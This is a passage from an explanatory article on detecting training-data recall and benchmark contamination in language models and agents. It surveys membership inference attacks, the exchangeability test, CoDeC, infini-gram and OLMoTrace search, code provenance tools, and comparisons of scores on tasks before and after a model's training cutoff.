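| Compare | 0.05 (−3.00) | 0.05 (−3.00) |
| holidays | 0.02 (−3.91) | 0.005 (−5.30) |
| with | 0.50 (−0.69) | 0.50 (−0.69) |
| last | 0.40 (−0.92) | 0.10 (−2.30) |
| year | 0.80 (−0.22) | 0.80 (−0.22) |

The loss is 1.75 under the tested model and 2.30 under the reference model, so the reference score is −0.55, which suggests membership. With K = 40, Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of the two least probable tokens, "holidays" and "Compare", which gives −3.45. Shi and colleagues used K = 20 on longer texts.

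*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% Prob tends to classify unseen text as training data if the text consists of common words. A later version of the method, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's score for how likely the other possible tokens were, but this requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

### MLE-bench's familiarity experiment

In 2024, Chan and colleagues used token probabilities to look for recall in MLE-bench and found no correlation between the GPT-4o base model's familiarity with a competition and the GPT-4o agent's performance on it. They defined familiarity with a document as the mean probability the base model gave to the document's tokens. For each competition, they averaged this over the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are typically by winners explaining their approach. They measured performance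 on a scale from the sample submission's score to the gold-medal score.

This is evidence against the idea that the agent does well mainly on competitions whose winning posts the model predicts best. It is much weaker evidence against recall in general, because the familiarity score is a poor measure of exposure. Without a reference model, a clearly written post that GPT-4o never saw can score higher than a badly written one that it memorised.

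Averaging probabilities instead of their logarithms also gives too little weight to the most informative words. In the invented example, the tested model makes both "holidays" and "last" four times as probable as the reference model does, so the two words contribute equally to the difference in loss. But "last" adds 0.06 to the mean probability and "holidays" only 0.003, though "holidays" expresses the winners' idea.

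Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation. Suppose exposure accounts for a quarter of the variation in familiarity, and the true correlation between exposure and performance is 0.4. The expected correlation between familiarity and performance is then 0.4 × √0.25, or 0.2. With 75 competitions, an observed correlation of zero between familiarity and performance is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.23, so the experiment could easily have missed a correlation of 0.2.

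There would also be no correlation if recall helped equally on every competition. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-4's base model could continue the data table of Kaggle's Titanic competition after seeing its first few rows, so some Kaggle material was certainly in that model's training data. If GPT-4o's training data included material from most competitions, differences in familiarity would mostly reflect writing style. Difficulty could hide an effect too, if harder competitions attract more discussion and the agent does worse on them for other reasons.

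A positive correlation would have been just as hard to interpret, because easy competitions may have more conventional write-ups. Comparing each winning post with an unpublished post about the same competition would control for difficulty and much of the difference in style.

### Early success and the problem of dates

The first results for language models looked promising. Shi and colleagues built the WikiMIA test from Wikipedia pages about events, with 394 members from before 2017 and 394 non-members from 2023 or later, after the tested models were trained. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for the loss. They also used Min-K% Prob to test GPT-3 on excerpts sampled from 100 copyrighted books. For nearly 90 of the books, it classed more than half of the excerpts as training data.

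In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison using the Pythia models, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The Pile's makers had set aside a test portion, so members and non-members came from the same sources and period. Five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters had AUCs below 0.6 on every source except GitHub code, where the highest was 0.72.

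Duan and colleagues then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. For the largest model, this alone made the attacks look much better:

| Attack | AUC, non-members from the same period | AUC, newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |

The model and the members hadn't changed. Newer articles contain new names and events, to which any older model assigns low probability, so the attacks were partly detecting the articles' age.

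*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how well a text's age alone can identify members, without using the model. On WikiMIA, the researchers guessed "member" if a text mentioned no date from 2023 or later. At a 5% false-positive rate, this rule found 52.3% of members, and a classifier that used only which words a text contained found 94.7%. The best published attack, which did use the model, found 43.2%.

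Das and colleagues beat the published attacks in this way on all eight datasets they examined, including some whose makers had tried to remove such differences. Even in a dataset that compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a file name connected with a conference deadline that month. Success on such datasets is therefore no evidence that an attack can detect membership, although the attacks may also detect something other than dates.

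Researchers still use date-based tests. *Gap-K%* (2026) uses WikiMIA to evaluate a new attack, though it also uses the test collection of Duan and colleagues. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with Kaggle. If they compared winners' posts from 2019 with posts from 2026, an attack could separate the two groups because the newer posts would mention newer models and libraries, even if the model had trained on neither group.

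### Near copies and paraphrases

Non-members can also share much of their text with members. On average, 77% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's unseen GitHub files occur somewhere in its training portion. A model can therefore have trained on most of a program in pieces without having trained on the file itself.

A membership test may also give different results for an exact copy of a document and a slightly edited one. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in members with others of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 5% of real non-members, the reference-model attack flagged 1.9% of the edited arXiv papers and 3.0% of the edited Wikipedia articles, so it was less likely to flag an edited member than a text the model had never seen.

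Paraphrasing has a similar effect in more recent tests. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), the average AUC of Min-K% Prob on the shortest texts is 0.623 for the originals and 0.581 for paraphrases. This matters for recall in research because a model may have learned a winning idea from a tutorial or a later paper without training on the winners' post. In that case, correctly classifying the post as a non-member would not be evidence that the idea was new to the model.

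### Stronger attacks, 2025 and 2026

The weak results of 2024 left open whether the attacks were too crude or there was no evidence to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known attacks, LiRA. It needs many reference models, each trained on a random half of a collection, so that any given text is in the training data of only some of them. The attacker then compares the tested model's loss on the text with the losses of the models trained on it and of those that weren't, and checks which group it resembles more.

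Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to test membership inference, and used 128 reference models per attack. Under typical training conditions, with each text seen once, the AUC never reached 0.7; it was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repetition made training texts easier to detect. When a small model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

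In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues came closer to the ideal experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with extra documents inserted. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. Their reference was the institute's own model, trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions. Because the choice was random, a test could not use dates to tell members from non-members.

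For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767. But at a 1% false-positive rate, with one threshold for all sources, the attack found 3.8% of members. If 100 of 1,000 documents were members, it would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about nine. Using a separate threshold for each source and a refined score raised the detection rate to 31.4%. However, no outsider would have such an exact reference model. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance.

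The detection rate is low partly because training on some documents makes similar ones more predictable. Being in the training data made an arXiv paper's tokens about 2.3% more probable, on a geometric average, than those of its matched partner. But the tokens of papers the researchers never inserted also became about 4.3% more probable, because the model had trained on extra arXiv papers. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of Kaggle posts will predict a new one well.

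Repetition helped here too. The attack found most members at a 1% false-positive rate once a paper had appeared somewhere between four and eight times. A widely reposted winning solution should therefore be easier to detect than an obscure one, provided the developer hasn't removed the duplicates. Timing also mattered, as papers from the earliest part of this training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

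### Pooling many documents

Weak evidence about single documents can add up. If membership shifts each document's score by half a standard deviation, the shift is easy to miss in one document. But the average score of 25 documents varies only a fifth as much (1/√25), so the same shift is 2.5 standard deviations of that average. Dataset inference uses this to test whether a model was trained on a whole collection.

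In *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues combined scores from paragraphs into scores for documents and collections. They concluded that membership inference works on language models, but only with many documents. In the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues would need 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, at a 5% false-alarm rate. They would need 14 pairs if they used a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 if they used the publicly downloadable version of OLMo from before the final training stage.

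Suitable non-members are hard to find. The winners' posts from 50 Kaggle competitions have no unpublished counterparts. Benchmark makers could create counterparts for their own reference solutions by writing two per task and publishing one at random. Unlike canary strings, this method would leave no marker for a developer to filter out, but it too would cover only new solutions.

### The order of a published test

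The exchangeability test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) does not need a separate set of texts known to be outside the training data. It relies on the fact that the order of questions in many benchmarks is arbitrary. A model trained on the benchmark file may have learned which question follows which, and so may assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, which a model that never saw the file should not do systematically.

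To run the test, a researcher joins the questions into one long text and gets its probability from the model. The researcher then shuffles the questions m times and ranks all m + 1 orders from most to least probable. If the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks, so the chance that it comes in the top r is r/(m + 1). Its rank is one more than the number of shuffled orders that beat it. The p-value is therefore

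p = (1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one) / (m + 1)

If two of 99 shuffled orders beat the published one, p is 3/100. If none does, p is 1/100, the lowest possible value with 99 shuffles. A p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles, each of which requires running the whole benchmark through the model.

Oren and colleagues avoid that problem by splitting the file into about 50 blocks. Within each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a standard t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

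Oren and colleagues tried this method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters that had trained on ten test sets, each a known number of times. The method detected none of the three sets that appeared once. For the seven that appeared at least ten times, every p-value was below one in ten billion. In further tests, detection became reliable at around four copies. They then tested public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a science test, which they treat as borderline. Across roughly 30 comparisons, clean models would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time.

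The guarantee against false alarms fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. Oren and colleagues suspected that the order wasn't arbitrary in at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, because the method flagged them for models that could not have trained on MMLU. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination from several of them in three chat models with about seven billion parameters. One of these benchmarks was XQuAD, which has several questions about each paragraph. If the researchers tested the file with those questions grouped together, even a model that had never seen XQuAD could assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones.

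For agents, the test could show only that a model trained on the file listing a benchmark's tasks. It doesn't apply to winners' notebooks and posts, which are scattered over many pages in no fixed order and so have no published sequence to test.

### CoDeC

A method from the chip maker NVIDIA, called CoDeC, checks whether examples from a dataset help the model predict the rest of it. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, take a text from the dataset and measure its average log probability. They then put another text from the same dataset in front of it and measure the original text again. The score is the share of texts that become less probable:

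CoDeC score = (number of texts with a lower log probability after the added example) / (number of texts tested)

If a model was not trained on a dataset of school mathematics problems, putting one problem before another makes the second easier to predict, because the first shows the usual length, style and vocabulary. A model that was trained on the dataset has already learned these features. Zawalski and colleagues argue that the added problem also disrupts memorised sequences, so the model gives the second problem a lower probability. The score is the percentage of texts whose probability falls, so it is 93% if this happens for 930 of 1,000 texts.

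In tests on 13 models whose training data is public, nearly all datasets from the training data scored above 80%, and nearly all unseen datasets scored below 60%. The dataset-level AUC was 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob and 75.7% for the loss.

That near-perfect figure is for whole datasets, and the training datasets differed from the unseen ones in more than exposure. The training datasets included Wikipedia, GitHub code and research papers. The unseen ones were newer and often of another kind, such as mathematics benchmarks, a computer log file and a meeting transcript. Zawalski and colleagues also gave four models extra training on particular datasets, and the score rose above 90% every time, including on datasets the models had not seen before. This is better evidence that training causes high scores, because the dataset stayed the same.

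But the score reflects familiarity with a type of text more than membership in the training data. After a model was trained further on part of MMLU, its scores were also high for MMLU questions it had not seen. In another experiment, OLMo 7B's scores were close to their final values after 10,000 of the 477,000 steps in its original training. By then the model had processed only about 2% of its training data, so it had probably not yet seen most of the texts in the test.

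Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data. The method also detects training on reworded questions, which can be an advantage when testing for benchmark contamination. But a high score on winners' posts might show only that the model was trained on many Kaggle posts, which is almost certain anyway.

### Applying the tests to agents

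Outsiders usually can't run these tests on the models behind the leading agents. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that all earlier attacks on language models known to its researchers needed at least the probabilities of the model's predictions. Closed models rarely provide these for text the user supplies. A developer can run the tests on its own models, as Chan and colleagues did at OpenAI. Anyone can run them on a model with downloadable weights, but if the training data is also public, searching it is a more direct way to check whether it contains a text.

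The training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent also changes its token probabilities. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through all of OLMo's later training, including reinforcement learning. About 89% of the average effect of membership remained, as did 74% of the AUC's advantage over chance, which would put the AUC at about 0.70. This is encouraging, but the reference model had the same training, so most of the changes in token probabilities cancelled out.

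CoDeC has no such reference model, and it failed on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, giving every dataset a score above 99%. Zawalski and colleagues found that the model's heavy training for chat and reasoning made it tend to end the text and start a conversation. Even putting an exact copy of a text before it lowered the probability the model assigned to that text. Models trained to work as agents may well have the same problem. Testing the base model would avoid it, but developers don't always release one.

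Even a confident finding that a text was in the training data doesn't show that the model can reproduce it verbatim. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack by Hayes and colleagues rated most likely to be members, 713 were, but the researchers could not extract any of these in practice. Given the first 50 tokens of the most extractable one, the model would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing the next 50. These were small models, and larger ones memorise more.

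A developer could use the design of the OLMo experiment to measure use directly. They would train two otherwise identical models, one with the winning posts for a set of competitions and one with unrelated posts in their place, and run both as agents. The difference in medal rates would show how much training on the winning posts had helped, including through strategy recall. Singh did something similar for programming answers in *LeakScale*. A model with 1 billion parameters would win too few medals for this to work, so the developer would have to repeat part of a much larger model's training.

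## Tracing an output to its source in the training data

Membership inference has to work from token probabilities because most developers keep their training data secret. When a developer publishes the data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models, anyone can search it for text the model produced.

### Searching trillions of tokens

The training data of OLMo 2 32B contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, far too many to read through for every query. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduced a search engine of the same name that avoids this by building a suffix array in advance. A suffix array is a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

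Suppose the entire training data is "the holiday effect beats the holiday trend". The suffix array is the middle column:

| Row | Starts at word | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | beats the holiday trend |
| 2 | 3 | effect beats the holiday trend |
| 3 | 2 | holiday effect beats the holiday trend |
| 4 | 6 | holiday trend |
| 5 | 1 | the holiday effect beats the holiday trend |
| 6 | 5 | the holiday trend |
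| 7 | 7 | trend |

Passages that begin with the same words are always next to each other. The phrase "the holiday" opens rows 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. To find those rows, the engine checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. A list of a trillion positions takes about 40 such steps. (The real index sorts tokens by their encoded ID numbers, but the principle is the same.)

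The same lookup finds partial matches. The phrase "the holiday dip" isn't in the data, but it would belong between rows 4 and 5. The longest match is always in one of the two neighbouring rows. Row 4 doesn't begin with any of the phrase's words and row 5 begins with "the holiday", so that is the longest match.

The index takes up 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for OLMo 2's data. Liu and colleagues built one for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on a single machine. It counts the occurrences of a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average.

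### What OLMoTrace shows

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to trace a model's response in about 4.5 seconds. It first finds every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or a line break.

Most of these matches are ordinary phrases. To filter them out, the tool multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens in the training data:

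span probability = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

For each stretch of text, the tool multiplies together the shares of the training data that its tokens make up. It keeps the stretches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the response. Four tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 10⁻⁸, while two rare tokens that each make up 0.001% give 10⁻¹⁰, so the tool ranks the shorter but more unusual phrase first. An earlier version kept the longest stretches, which led to less relevant documents.

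OLMoTrace then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by the distinctive words they share with the user's prompt and the response. The user sees the response with the matching stretches highlighted, next to excerpts from the documents. For most web documents, the user can also open the original page.

Many of the matches are still incidental. In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o judged only 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant. In one published example, OLMo solves a contest mathematics problem, and the tool highlights the model's calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. That line is in the training data, but most people solving the problem would write it too.

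The rule about full stops and line breaks makes the tool less useful for code. It can show a copied function only as separate lines, and it would probably split the weight of 0.37 in the electricity competition at the decimal point. A researcher could instead search infini-gram directly for the whole passage. If a complete index doesn't contain the passage, even with different spacing, the model can't have copied it whole from one training document. The model may still have learned the idea from a document that words it differently.

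Only the developers of closed models could run the same search on their training data. The EU's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of training content, but not a copy that outsiders could search.

### Tracing code

Renaming variables breaks up exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect by taking fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code and replacing some of the names with random strings. It compares OLMoTrace with winnowing, the fingerprint method behind MOSS, and with its own hybrid tool. The hybrid uses embeddings to find the 100 most similar pieces of code, then ranks those by their shared fingerprints.

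The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the original's place in the search results. It would be 100% if the original always came first and 50% if it always came second.

| Fragment length | OLMoTrace | Winnowing | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

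The hybrid's main advantage over winnowing is speed, because its search time grows much more slowly with the size of the collection. However, the test collection held only 100,000 pieces of code, a tiny number compared with the billions in a model's training data. Every fragment also had an original in the collection, so the test doesn't show how often the tool would find a convincing "source" for code that somebody wrote independently.

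Gurioli and colleagues left out more heavily altered code, and with it most strategy recall, because such code may be generalised from many sources and so have no single original.

Public archives can help identify where a matching file came from. Software Heritage (2026) reports that its archive holds 28 billion source files. Each file has an identifier computed from its contents, so identical files share an identifier wherever they appear. The Stack v2, an open dataset used to train the model StarCoder2, comes from this archive and includes the identifiers. A match in that dataset therefore leads back to a repository, its authors and the dates of their changes. For a closed model, finding a file in the archive shows only that the code was public. *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons*, by the archive's director (Di Cosmo, 2026), mentions early prototypes of similarity search but calls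 attribution of models' output "challenging".

Some commercial coding assistants also point out matches with public code. GitHub Copilot checks its suggestions and the surrounding code (about 150 characters) against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. According to GitHub, fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match. The index can be a few months out of date and omits code outside GitHub, so it would miss a winning notebook that exists only on Kaggle. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has edited.

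The documentation for other assistants is less detailed. Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* says the assistant cites its source when it "directly quotes at length", but doesn't say how long the quote must be. *Code references*, in the documentation for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, doesn't specify a length either, and Kiro's code reference feature is off by default.

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced that the agent's session logs now show code matches, with links to the original code. This helps an audit because the log can also show whether the agent opened the source repository earlier in the run.

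Someone has to read the long matches between a model's output and its training data, because a long match can be just commonplace code. GitHub (2021) compared 453,780 of Copilot's Python suggestions with the model's actual training data and found 473 with an overlap of at least 60 words or symbols. Removing repeats left 185, of which 144 were repetitive text, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual way of doing something. The other 41 looked like recitation. The model is long out of date, so current rates may be very different.

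### Reworded equivalents of test items

Neither exact search nor fingerprints can find a task that someone has described in completely different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a later model from the Allen Institute. They covered 1% of the data from the main training stages and all the data used to turn the base model into an assistant.

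The researchers used embeddings to find the 100 training texts from each dataset that were most similar to each test item, then had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each text was a semantic duplicate. All 257 test items from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did just over three-quarters of 468 contest problems from CodeForces. When the researchers checked only the closest text, the CodeForces share was 28.4%, so the result depends heavily on how many texts they checked.

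The 1% sample makes these shares too low, since a text that occurs once in the full data has only a 1% chance of being in the sample. But the judge also counted texts that covered only part of a task or went beyond it, which raises the shares. Many duplicates probably didn't come from the benchmarks. MBPP includes tasks such as flattening a nested list, which programmers have solved and explained many times.

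At least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the last stage of its training. The model's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the copied puzzles, but the stage used about 169,000 prompts, so general improvement could also explain it. Comparing the gains on copied and uncopied puzzles of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

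### How much the duplicates raise scores

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 further on copies or reworded versions of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. They added MuSR, a set of murder mysteries for the model to solve. To reword a mystery, they kept the logic that identifies the murderer and generated a new story around it. Some versions also had different irrelevant clues.

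| Benchmark | Score before | Training examples | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | 66.0% | Reworded, three versions | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | Different Python solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% |

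Training on texts that were merely similar to the test items barely changed the scores on MuSR and MBPP but lowered the score on ZebraLogic to 22.9%.

The researchers also tested a smaller proportion of duplicates. They had estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training texts were semantic duplicates of a typical MBPP item. To match that rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded mysteries, four for each of 125 MuSR items. Olmo 3 then scored 66.4% on the seen half and 54.4% on the unseen half, compared with 50.0% after training on ordinary examples alone. In a later repeat, the gains were 16.9 and 11.4 percentage points, and two Qwen models showed similar gains.

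This dose is realistic for easy programming exercises but not for murder mysteries, because the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment shows that a small share of reworded test items can raise a score considerably, but it doesn't show that this has happened to MuSR.

### Recall or a narrow skill

The MuSR gains can't come mainly from remembered answers, because the model improved just as much on mysteries it hadn't trained on. It seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery, partly by imitating the worked solutions that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote for the training examples. On MBPP, exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half, which looks much more like memory of particular solutions.

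Spiesberger and colleagues call improvement that stays within one benchmark "shallow generalization". After training on MuSR, the model did no better on another set of detective puzzles, so its higher MuSR score overstates its progress in general reasoning. The label doesn't fit every result, because training on different Python solutions to MBPP exercises also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

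Finding a semantic duplicate of a task therefore doesn't show whether an agent recalled the solution. Suppose a search for the holiday correction finds 200 posts about forecasting bus journeys and ice-cream sales, but none about electricity. An agent that uses the correction in the electricity competition has applied a familiar method to a new problem. Its medal is good evidence that it can apply the correction to other data, but not that it could have invented it.

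### Whether the source changed the output

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the response. To test whether a document had an effect, a developer could retrain the model without it and see whether the same response became less likely. Doing this separately for billions of documents is impossible, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the result without retraining.

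The classic method, influence functions, estimates how removing a document would shift the model's parameters and how that shift would affect the output:

rise in the output's loss ≈ (1/n) × g_outputᵀ H⁻¹ g_document

Here n is the number of training documents. Each g is a gradient, a list of how much the loss on that text would change if each parameter changed slightly. H describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the parameters move. Without H, the formula multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. In a model with two parameters, an output with gradient (2, 1) and a document with gradient (3, 0) give 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. The positive result means removing the document should make the output less likely. A document with gradient (0, −1) gives −1, so removing it should make the output slightly more likely.

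H has an entry for every pair of parameters, which is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so practical methods have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document, which takes roughly as much computation as training on all the data once more. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. Finding candidates with a text search and estimating influence only for those would take less computation, but it would miss influential documents that the search didn't find.

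Checking the estimates is difficult too. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a method for attributing a model's behaviour to its training data, uses a test called FTRACE-TREX. Researchers train a language model on a set of abstracts and pick out the facts it gets right only after that training. An attribution method then has to find the abstracts that state each fact. The correct abstracts are known, but the test rewards finding matching text, which an ordinary search engine might do well without any information about the model. A stricter test would remove the documents a method ranks highest, retrain the model and check whether it still gets the fact right.

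Even a perfect estimate of one document's influence could mislead when many documents contain the same material. Of the 41 recitations in Copilot's early trial, 35 matched code that appeared in more than 100 files. Removing any one of those files would probably have changed almost nothing, but the model could hardly have recited the code if all of them had been removed.

The same applies to research strategies. Suppose an agent proposes the holiday correction in 60% of its runs. Retraining the model without the winners' post might leave that figure at 60%, because 200 other posts explain the same idea. That would show only that the agent didn't need that particular post. Retraining it without any of the 201 posts might reduce the figure to 10%, which would show that most of its proposals depended on published explanations of the idea.

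## Tasks newer than the model's training data

Removing every explanation of an idea from a model's training data is rarely practical. An easier way to limit recall is to test the model on tasks that were still unpublished when the developer collected that data. The training cutoff is the date at which the developer says the data ends. A post-cutoff task is one whose content and solution both appeared after that date.

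LiveCodeBench, which began in 2024, applies this idea to programming. It keeps collecting problems from contest websites and records when each one appeared, so anyone can score a model on only the problems newer than the model's training cutoff. If the score drops sharply at that date, the model may have seen some of the older problems.

A benchmark like this constantly needs new tasks because each new model has a later training cutoff. Repairing a benchmark's tests doesn't make its tasks newer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and discarded 89, but the developers' fixes for the remaining tasks are still public.

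### Scores before and after the cutoff

*AlgoBench* (2026) sorts programming problems by year. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of those from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. On altered versions of the problems, its score hardly changed between the two years (44.2% for 2020 and 40.7% for 2024). This suggests that familiarity helped on the older originals, and that the gap wasn't simply due to the newer problems being harder.

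*AlgoBench* uses the gap between scores on original and altered problems to measure how much memorisation can contribute. The gap was 38.2 percentage points for problems from 2020 and still 23.1 for those from 2024. GPT-4o's training cutoff is October 2023, so it can't have trained on most of the 2024 problems. Most of the gap probably comes from the altered problems being harder, and only about 15 points depend on the problems' age.

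In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o's pass rate was 19.2 percentage points lower in Java (32.8%) and 14.2 points lower in Scala (21.6%) on tasks newer than its training cutoff than on older ones. It stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which have much less public code. If the problems had only become harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages. However, the Haskell score could not have fallen much if the model was solving only the easiest problems.

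Results for research tasks are less clear. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents receive a broad question from a machine-learning paper and run experiments to rediscover its findings. Each agent gets a score out of 100 that combines how many of the paper's findings it reports and how many of its own claims match them.

| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before cutoff | GPT-5, after |
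|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.6 | 42.1 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Medium | 28.7 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 31.7 |
| Hard | 12.2 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 22.5 |

*FIRE-Bench* concludes that older tasks give no consistent advantage. But the comparison divides only 40 tasks among six groups for each model, and the spread within most groups is 9 to 23 points, so an advantage of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

Newer tasks can also be easier. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed a larger share of compiler bugs when the official fix came after the model's release, possibly because the newer set contained fewer medium and hard bugs. Experts reviewed the patches from one of the two agent programs and rejected every patch that had passed the tests. A pass rate that holds steady on newer tasks is weak evidence against recall if the passing solutions are wrong.

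All these models are old by late 2026, which is partly unavoidable because a model has to be out for some time before there are enough newer tasks to test it on.

### Recency without recall

A model's performance can drop after its training cutoff even when no recall is possible. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. When they split each model's questions at the middle date, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half. A simple before-and-after check would count this difference as leakage.

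The models legitimately knew more about events close to their cutoff than about later ones. Similarly, a model may do worse on newer programming tasks because they use library versions it has never seen. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this effect from that of memorised answers, however many questions the test contains.

One remedy is to look for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as tasks get newer, whereas a model can't memorise answers published after its training data ends. But the drop may be small even if leakage is common, because when the developer collects the data, the web has little discussion of tasks from the last few weeks before the cutoff.

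### Cutoffs, later training and reused ideas

Published training cutoffs are approximate, and parts of a solution may circulate before the task does. For example, a paper published in March may have appeared as a preprint the previous autumn. Even partial knowledge can make a large difference in forecasting, where the usual penalty is the squared error. Suppose a model with no leaked knowledge would give an event a 60% chance, and the event happens. The penalty is 0.4², or 0.16. If partial recall moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.04.

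Developers also keep training models after the main run, sometimes on newer data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for signs that coding models recalled a benchmark's hidden tests. In ordinary attempts at 63 tasks, it found possible recall in nine for Kimi K3.1 Pro and one for the earlier Kimi K3. It also found that recent base models could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

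Researchers can check whether a model recalls supposedly new material by asking about it. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which tests whether agents can propose research ideas, gave five models the titles of ten papers published after the test's cutoff and asked what the papers contained. It used only titles because an abstract would reveal the content. It found no reliable recall. But with ten papers, a model that could recall a quarter of all the papers would still have about a 6% chance of recognising none of the ten.

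New tasks may also reuse old material. RepoBench, a test of code completion across whole projects, is refreshed to reduce contamination, and one version contains only projects created in the last three months of 2023. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested statistically whether three models had trained on these projects. It flagged one Java project for all three models. A project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018.

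Rewording a task doesn't remove the benefit of having seen its answer. In the LeakScale experiments, Singh found that models trained on a task's answer also did better on reworded versions of the task. PatchBench puts old security flaws in altered code, so ideas from the originals may carry over in the same way. If an agent can search the web, it can look up solutions to even the newest tasks.

### Comparing the drop with an unexposed model

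A second model can help separate exposure from difficulty. Suppose one model had access to the older tasks during training, while another finished training before either set appeared:

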